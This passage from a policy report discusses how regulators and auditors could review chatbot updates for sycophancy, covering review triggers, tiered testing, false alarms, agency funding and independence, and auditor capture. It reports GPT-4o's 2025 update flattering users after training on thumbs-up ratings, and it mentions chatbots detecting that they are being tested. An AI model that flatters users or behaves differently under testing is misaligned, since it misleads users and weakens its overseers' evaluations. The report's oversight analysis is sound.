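A company could also relabel a change to keep it out of review. If a law covered only new models, for example, the company could make its chatbot warmer by changing the system prompt. No company is on record as doing this to avoid a sycophancy review, since no such review has been compulsory. But the EU code's exception for models "already proven comparably safe", as the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarizes it, gives companies a similar incentive.

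### California's trigger and the April 2025 update

OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle. Would California's law on children's chatbots have treated it as a "substantial modification" and required the company to assess the risks first?

A rule covering material changes to a model's performance or functionality would probably have applied to OpenAI's April 25 update to GPT-4o, but for reasons unrelated to flattery. In its release notes, OpenAI wrote that it had improved the model's problem-solving in science and mathematics, which sounds like a change in performance, and the way it chose what to remember, which sounds like a change in functionality. OpenAI also mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds", which made it "more proactive". If OpenAI had released only those changes, it could have argued that they weren't material.

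The same argument could be made about many of the updates in 2026. When OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's tone on February 10, Altman called it "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). He may well have been right, but a company can't always tell how big a change is. After an update in August 2024, OpenAI admitted that it would have liked to explain exactly how the answers differed but was still researching how to measure that.

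The law's wording might lead a cautious company to assess every update. GovBuddy's copy of the text defines a substantial modification by what the update does to the chatbot, and doesn't mention what the company expected. A prosecutor could therefore argue afterward that an update that made the chatbot flatter millions of teenagers was obviously material, and seek a penalty for each affected child. OpenAI's conclusion from the episode, that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", would also make it awkward to argue for doing less.

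Even so, an assessment without a test for flattery would probably have found no added risk, so the law would not have required an outside audit.

A better trigger would be a measured shift in the chatbot's behavior. The company would run the same test on every change that reaches users, whatever it calls the change, and a shift beyond chance variation would lead to a closer look. The FDA's change plans for medical devices similarly set in advance what an update must pass. This approach works only if the test measures the right things, but the company wouldn't have to guess whether users will find a change subtle.

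### Matching the review to the change

Suppose a company updates its chatbot 12 times in a year, and a reviewer handles the updates as follows:

1. **Every update** goes through automatic tests, which take one day.
2. **Three updates** whose scores have moved also go to experts, who spend five more days reading conversations and talking with the new version.
3. **One update**, a major change, also gets a 30-day trial with people.

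The total is 12 × 1 + 3 × 5 + 1 × 30 = 57 days of review. A 30-day trial of every update would take 12 × 30 = 360 days.

These totals understate the difference for users. If the major change is one of the three that the experts examine, nine updates wait one day, two wait six days and one waits 36. If every update goes through a trial, each arrives a month late. The reviewer could run several trials at once, but some results would be out of date before they were ready. A 30-day trial that began when OpenAI released its March 3 model would have ended on April 2, 17 days after OpenAI changed that model. The example also understates the delay from trials, because it leaves out the time needed to recruit people and analyze the results.

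The automatic tests would have to run on the product as people use it, with its current system prompt, routing and memory. The reviewer should compare each version with the one before it and with a fixed version from, say, a year earlier. Otherwise five small increases in flattery could each pass review even if the combined change would not.

Outsiders can work this fast only if they have standing access, with accounts, contracts and test scenarios set up before the update is ready. OpenAI has given outside laboratories early versions of some models since GPT-4 and praises "sustained relationships" with them. For GPT-5, METR received a first version on July 10, 2025, and delivered preliminary results on August 1, six days before the launch. It did much of its work while OpenAI was still finishing the model, so three weeks of testing didn't have to delay the launch by three weeks. But the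 early version may differ from the final one. If the April 2025 flattery came from a combination of changes, a version that lacked one of them might have seemed fine.

Charnock and colleagues suggest lighter access for minor updates, with testers able to question the model but see little else. That would usually be enough for a sycophancy test. They also recommend that companies appoint one person to deal with testers and use standard terms to avoid negotiating before every test. Standing access still depends on the agreement behind it. UK AISI had worked with Anthropic before the company left it out of the Mythos 5.1 launch.

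Developers can also reduce delay by releasing the update to a small share of users while the review continues. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model, meant only to improve the length of answers, within a week because automatic monitoring had found more content that broke its rules. Gradual release should work this way, but such monitoring may not detect flattery, and OpenAI's small trial in April 2025 did not detect it. Developers should also choose the first users at random. After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI said it might add an "alpha" phase for volunteers, but volunteers who enjoy trying new chatbots may be quicker to spot a strange tone than to become dependent on the chatbot.

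Urgent fixes need an exemption from review before release. When OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday to tone down the flattery, even a one-day test would have left the worse version in place until Monday night. Going back to a version that has already passed review should need no permission. A new fix is riskier, since a prompt written in a hurry can cause new problems. The company could release it immediately, state what harm it is meant to stop and run the usual tests within a few days. These requirements would discourage companies from labeling routine tone changes as emergencies.

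The scheme's main weakness is the one-day test, because an update that nobody expects to matter gets no further review unless its scores change. The April 2025 update might have passed a test for the wrong kind of flattery. To limit this risk, the reviewer could send the experts a few randomly chosen updates a year, including ones whose scores haven't changed, though each expert review would add five days.

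### False alarms and the power to block

A test that is usually right can still be wrong about most of the updates it flags. Suppose that 5 of 100 updates are harmful, and that a test gives the right answer 90% of the time for both harmful and harmless updates. On average, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Harmless updates | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |
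| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

The test flags about 14 updates, of which 4.5, or about a third, are harmful. False alarms outnumber correct flags because far more updates are harmless than harmful. The test is much more reliable when it clears an update, since only about one in 170 cleared updates is harmful.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common harmful updates are. It would be about 69% if 20 in 100 updates were harmful, and about 8% if only one were. Nobody knows the real rate of harmful updates. OpenAI's notes from July 2024 to August 2026 record two models that it withdrew because of how they behaved, GPT-4o in April 2025 and o4-mini in June. This count leaves out any harmful updates whose faults the company didn't notice.

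If a regulator had to block every flagged update, it would stop two good ones for each bad one, and some of the good ones would contain safety fixes. Companies would soon have a strong case that the test was arbitrary. A flag should therefore lead to a closer review, not an automatic ban. If experts then reviewed the 14 flagged updates and were also right 90% of the time, they would flag about four harmful updates and one harmless one, so about 81% of the updates that failed both checks would be harmful. However, almost one in five harmful updates would now get through, compared with one in ten after the first test alone.

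This calculation assumes that the experts' mistakes are independent of the test's. Checks that share a flaw, such as OpenAI's reliance on thumbs-up ratings in both training and A/B tests, are likely to be wrong in the same cases. A second check is much more useful if it relies on different evidence, such as clinicians' reviews of whole conversations or live conversations from a small release.

Whether to hold an update also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Holding all 14 flagged updates is worthwhile if releasing a harmful one is more than about twice as bad as delaying a harmless one (9.5 ÷ 4.5 is roughly 2.1). That condition seems easy to meet for a five-day delay. It is much harder to meet for an indefinite ban, since users would lose the benefits of the good updates altogether.

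The best case is therefore for letting the reviewer pause a launch briefly. The reviewer could hold a flagged update for, say, five days, and then the company could launch it unless the reviewer had found separate evidence of harm. If a chatbot had 12 updates a year, the test in this example would flag fewer than two of them, and the pauses would total about eight days. A longer block would require stronger evidence, and the company should be able to respond with its own data.

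OpenAI did something like this in May 2026, when it checked GPT-5.5 Instant's lower score for emotional reliance against a trial with real users. Under outside review, someone outside OpenAI would have judged whether the trial was a good enough check.

A reviewer can also act on weaker evidence if the pause is short. The unease of OpenAI's testers in April 2025 was a weak reason to cancel a launch, but it would have justified delaying it five days to read conversations.

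## Whether regulators and auditors have the capacity and independence

A reviewer who holds an update for five days needs staff who can read hundreds of conversations in that time and report a fault without losing their jobs or their access to the next model. The US testing center is short of money and independence. Britain's institute is better off but has no legal powers, and the agencies that have such powers have little experience of testing chatbots.

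### Staff, money and powers

CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to IFP, a think tank that wants the center to grow, it gets about $10 million a year from Congress and had about $5 million more from a government loan in fiscal year 2026. IFP estimates that the center needs at least $84 million a year for its tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan, which mostly concern national security and competition with China. The president has requested $27 million for the center in fiscal year 2027.

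Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June that would write the center into law. According to FedScoop, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise the center's funding to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would need.

UK AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its parent ministry, DSIT, reports that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, nearly twice its current yearly budget, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

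The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many were lawyers and policy specialists. It can appoint outside experts to evaluate models, and in 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, some of it on harmful manipulation.

The FTC is much larger. It asked Congress for about $384 million and 1,100 staff for fiscal year 2026, but it also has to deal with mergers, scams and robocalls. State attorneys general have similar powers to demand documents and sue, but they would probably have to hire experts to test a chatbot.

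| Body | Resources | Most relevant expertise | Legal powers over chatbots | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | About $10 million a year (2026), plus a loan | Cyber, biology, chemistry, measurement | None; access is voluntary | Restricted since June 2026 |
| UK AISI | £66 million a year; 100+ technical staff (2026) | Security risks, persuasion | None; access is voluntary | Publishes often, but not everything |
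| EU AI Office | 125+ staff (2025) | Law, policy, technology | Can evaluate general-purpose models; the Commission can fine their makers | Limited by confidentiality rules |
| FTC | $384 million, 1,100 staff (2026 request) | Consumer law, economics | Can demand information and sue | Can publish reports without trade secrets |
| State attorneys general | No combined figure | Consumer law | Can demand information and sue | Court filings are mostly public |
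| Private evaluators | No combined figure | Varies | Only what a contract gives them | Depends on the contract |
| Academic groups | No combined figure | Psychology, medicine, surveys | None | Free, unless they sign an agreement |

### The reports about CAISSI

On November 8, 2026, the Associated Press described the US center for AI safety as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the story fear the government could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House didn't respond to specific questions,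 and the story gives no example of an altered finding.

In April, the White House removed the center's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Since then, NIST director Arvind Raman has run the center alongside his main job.

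The center still publishes some of its work, despite a reported pause. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409. NIST's list of the center's publications includes assessments of two Chinese models released since mid-June, as well as guidance for developers. The pause may apply mainly to American models, though no official seems to have said so. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center publish again, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

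These problems would matter more in a review of a chatbot's character than in a test of its hacking skills. Another tester can repeat the attack if CAISSI says that a model broke into a network, but if it says that a chatbot is too warm, people will want to see the conversations, the grading rules and the results for competing chatbots. If the center doesn't publish these, people would have to trust its judgment, and its reported ties to the White House give them reason to doubt it. Another director might lose the job over a good sycophancy score for Claude, and a bad score could look like retaliation against Anthropic.

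The center's official purpose is also a poor fit for this kind of testing. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is supposed to test for national security risks and guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. That second task would put it in an awkward position if European regulators cited its sycophancy scores against an American company.

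UK AISI seems freer to say unwelcome things. In late November 2026, it said that current methods of keeping AI safe have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). But that statement covered the whole field. Publishing a bad result about one company's most popular product a week before launch would be riskier for the institute, because that company could refuse to share its next model. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

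The FTC's independence is in doubt too. President Trump fired both of its Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and his AI Action Plan told the agency to review earlier investigations that might burden AI innovation. State attorneys general don't answer to the president, but voters elect most of them, so they may prefer cases that attract publicity.

### Why skills don't transfer easily

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on September 30, 2026, lists six teams, none of which was hiring. The page mentions software engineers, AI researchers, measurement scientists and experts in cybersecurity and biological security, but no clinicians or child-development researchers.

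A biologist can tell whether a chatbot's instructions leave out a difficult step in growing a virus, but that expertise doesn't help in judging its reply to a user who says radio signals are coming through the walls. A clinician who has treated psychosis would know that arguing with such a person can backfire, and might look for a reply that neither accepts the belief nor attacks it. A child-development researcher could judge whether a ten-year-old will take a chatbot's "I missed you" literally. A survey methodologist would know how to ask about loneliness without suggesting the answer, and what to do when the loneliest participants drop out.

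Few clinicians and psychologists can run 10,000 simulated conversations or tell whether a chatbot has detected that it is being tested, so a team testing for consumer harms also needs engineers and statisticians. Some of them could come from a security institute.

CAISSI's Applied Systems team probably comes closest to having the right methods. It runs field tests of what users prefer and studies of "uplift", meaning how much an AI system helps people do something. In November the center asked for comments on a draft guide to such studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). An uplift study can compare people who have an AI system with people who don't, much like the trials of emotional reliance. But researchers can usually measure uplift when participants finish a task, whereas attachment takes weeks to develop. The field tests also measure user preferences,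 which misled OpenAI in April 2025.

The government can buy expertise it lacks. The company Scale AI worked with the center on a 600-question chemistry test, with questions selected by experts and checked by reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject and that Scale says it could do the same "across any domains that they care about", which would presumably include flattery. However, the chemistry test came out 20 months after the partnership began. Meta also bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, so if Scale wrote a flattery test, Meta would have a stake in the company that wrote the test for its own chatbot.

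### Would consumer tests take people from other work?

A consumer team of 20 would cost about $7 million a year at IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, including overhead. That is nearly half of CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2026. With none of its teams hiring, the center could hardly take on this work without neglecting other work. Its parent agency, NIST, also has little to spare, having lost more than 700 positions since Trump returned to office, according to CyberScoop.

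The same team would use less than a tenth of UK AISI's current budget, but the institute's other work is getting more expensive. It found that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking skills because the model needs a lot of computing time to reach its full ability, and warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). If the institute shortened its cyber tests to fund a study of loneliness, it might miss a much more serious danger.

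New money would avoid most of this conflict, although the two kinds of work would still compete for engineers who can build automated tests.

The most serious conflict is over companies' goodwill, which UK AISI needs to get access to their models. If the institute publishes a poor emotional reliance score and the company responds by withholding its next model, the institute can't test that model for biological weapons risks either. This is a strong argument for giving consumer tests to someone else, or for making access a legal duty. On the other hand, although nobody has tried it, a consumer role could bring money to the security work, because voters who worry about their children's chatbots might support a larger budget for an institute that also tested those chatbots.

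### When the company chooses and pays its auditor

Most proposals for private audits let the company hire the auditor. Suppose an auditor earns $200,000 for each review of a chatbot and hopes to do 12 of them. A harsh first report could cost it the other 11 reviews, or $2.2 million. If an auditor that approves a bad chatbot has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $22 million to outweigh that loss. At a 50% chance, it would have to exceed $4.4 million. If the auditor's future work doesn't depend on pleasing the company, even a small penalty may be enough.

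Audits have failed when companies hired their own auditors. Under a 2012 settlement with the FTC, Facebook had to hire an outside firm every two years to assess its privacy program. PwC's 2017 assessment covered the period when Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained users' data, yet it found the program effective. A 2019 settlement let the FTC approve and remove the assessor and barred the assessor from relying mainly on what Facebook's managers say. The maker of PIP breast implants also chose and paid the certifier that missed its fraud.

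An auditor can depend on a company without receiving a fee. A private tester may need early access to the next model to stay relevant, and a university laboratory may need free use of a model to afford its experiments. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice what the government is spending on the lab. This is less troubling because the lab will look for biological threats, not evaluate chatbots. But a chatbot tester with the same arrangement could lose valuable credits if it offended either company.

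### Remedies that have worked elsewhere

The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors reported only 7% of factories exceeding the limit for particulate pollution, when 59% actually did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers then changed the system so that the regulator assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

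Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers tested the changes together, so it isn't clear how much each one contributed. A chatbot regulator could copy most of the system, but rechecking the auditors' work would be harder, because two honest people can grade the same conversation differently. The regulator would have to keep the transcripts and specify the grading rules. It would also need enough qualified auditors to choose from, because assigning them at random would make little difference if there were only two.

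The money for a central fund is easier to find. A yearly charge of one cent per weekly user would raise about $10 million from ChatGPT alone, as much as Congress gives CAISI. A small companion app would pay very little, although its review might cost nearly as much as ChatGPT's. American companies already pay similar compulsory fees to a board that inspects their financial auditors.

Registration, which California will require of AI auditors, lets a regulator exclude dishonest or unqualified firms. It does little to stop auditors from going easy on a company to win repeat business if the company can still choose the most lenient registered firm. A limit on how many years in a row an auditor may serve the same company would help, but each new auditor would have to learn how the product works.

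A duty to report serious findings makes it harder for a company to hide them. US securities law has imposed one on financial auditors since 1995. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act and the company doesn't deal with it, the company must tell the regulator. If the company fails to do so, the auditor must. A similar law could require chatbot auditors to report, for example, that a new version often encourages users to stop their medication. Companies might respond by showing auditors less, so the law would also have to specify what auditors are entitled to see.

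A right to publish would protect auditors and researchers from needing a company's approval first, as METR needed OpenAI's. The company could have a fixed period, perhaps ten days, to point out errors and remove trade secrets, after which the tester could publish. This right matters most for tests of a chatbot's character, because readers may disagree with the tester's standard and need to see how the tester applied it.

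In the Federation of American Scientists proposal for outside assessment of cyber tests, assessors would advise and government agencies would keep the final decision, which is another useful safeguard. A consumer regulator could likewise have one body write the test, another run it and a third decide how to respond to the result. But each handover takes time, which is scarce in a review of a few days.

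### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers who test a public chatbot without permission usually have to create fake users and send messages automatically, which may break the company's terms of service. The company can close their accounts, as Facebook did in 2021 to New York University researchers who were studying political ads on its platform. It can also sue, as X, formerly Twitter, did in 2023 after the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, published critical research about the platform. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, but a university might still not want to risk a similar lawsuit by testing a chatbot for sycophancy.

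Criminal prosecution is less likely. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a computer don't break the main federal hacking law merely by misusing information they are allowed to see. In 2022 the Justice Department also told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy is about finding security flaws, and it is unclear whether excessive flattery counts as one.

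Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed a "safe harbor", in which companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. A law could make this compulsory, provided that researchers stay away from other people's conversations, avoid overloading the service and promptly report dangerous findings to the company. The safe harbor wouldn't give researchers access to unreleased models, but they could test an update on the day it came out, and companies would expect them to.

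### Who could do which part

Giving one institute all the tests is most realistic in Britain, where UK AISI has early access to models, experience with large trials and new funding. It would need a wider mandate, clinicians and child-development researchers, and preferably a legal right to see models, so that a company couldn't end the institute's security work by withdrawing access after a bad consumer score. In the United States, CAISI would need all of this plus a permanent director, several times its present budget and a guarantee that it can publish. Establishing it in law would help, but would not quickly restore trust in the administration's oversight of AI. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies and the administration's openness to outside interests have undermined that trust.

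A separate consumer body would protect the security testers' access and could hire people with the right skills from the start. It might be a non-profit, like the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars, or a unit of the FTC. The FTC already has power over deceptive and unfair products, but companies may be reluctant to show unreleased models to an agency that could later sue over them. A new body would need independent funding, a legal right of access and probably a few years to develop tests that people trust.

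Licensed private auditors could start sooner and handle many products at once. A draft federal bill described by Transformer would have CAISSI license and oversee them. Companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. CAISSI would need to do less testing itself, but a politicized center could still favor lenient auditors or withdraw the license of one that annoyed the White House. To work well, this system would need randomly assigned auditors and a regulator with some independence and enough money to recheck their work.

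Giving academics access is the cheapest option and brings in the clinicians and psychologists whom the security institutes lack. These researchers need legal protection, clean test accounts, version numbers and grants that don't come from the companies they study. But academics choose their own subjects and often take months to publish, and no one can require them to examine an update within days. They are better suited to developing the tests and finding out whether a score predicts harm to people, while a permanent staff runs the tests on each new version.

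Any division of the work also needs a rule for handling findings that are another body's responsibility. A psychologist posing as a suicidal user may discover that the chatbot will explain how to make a poison gas. If the consumer body's agreement with the company forbids it to share results, the security institute might never hear about this.
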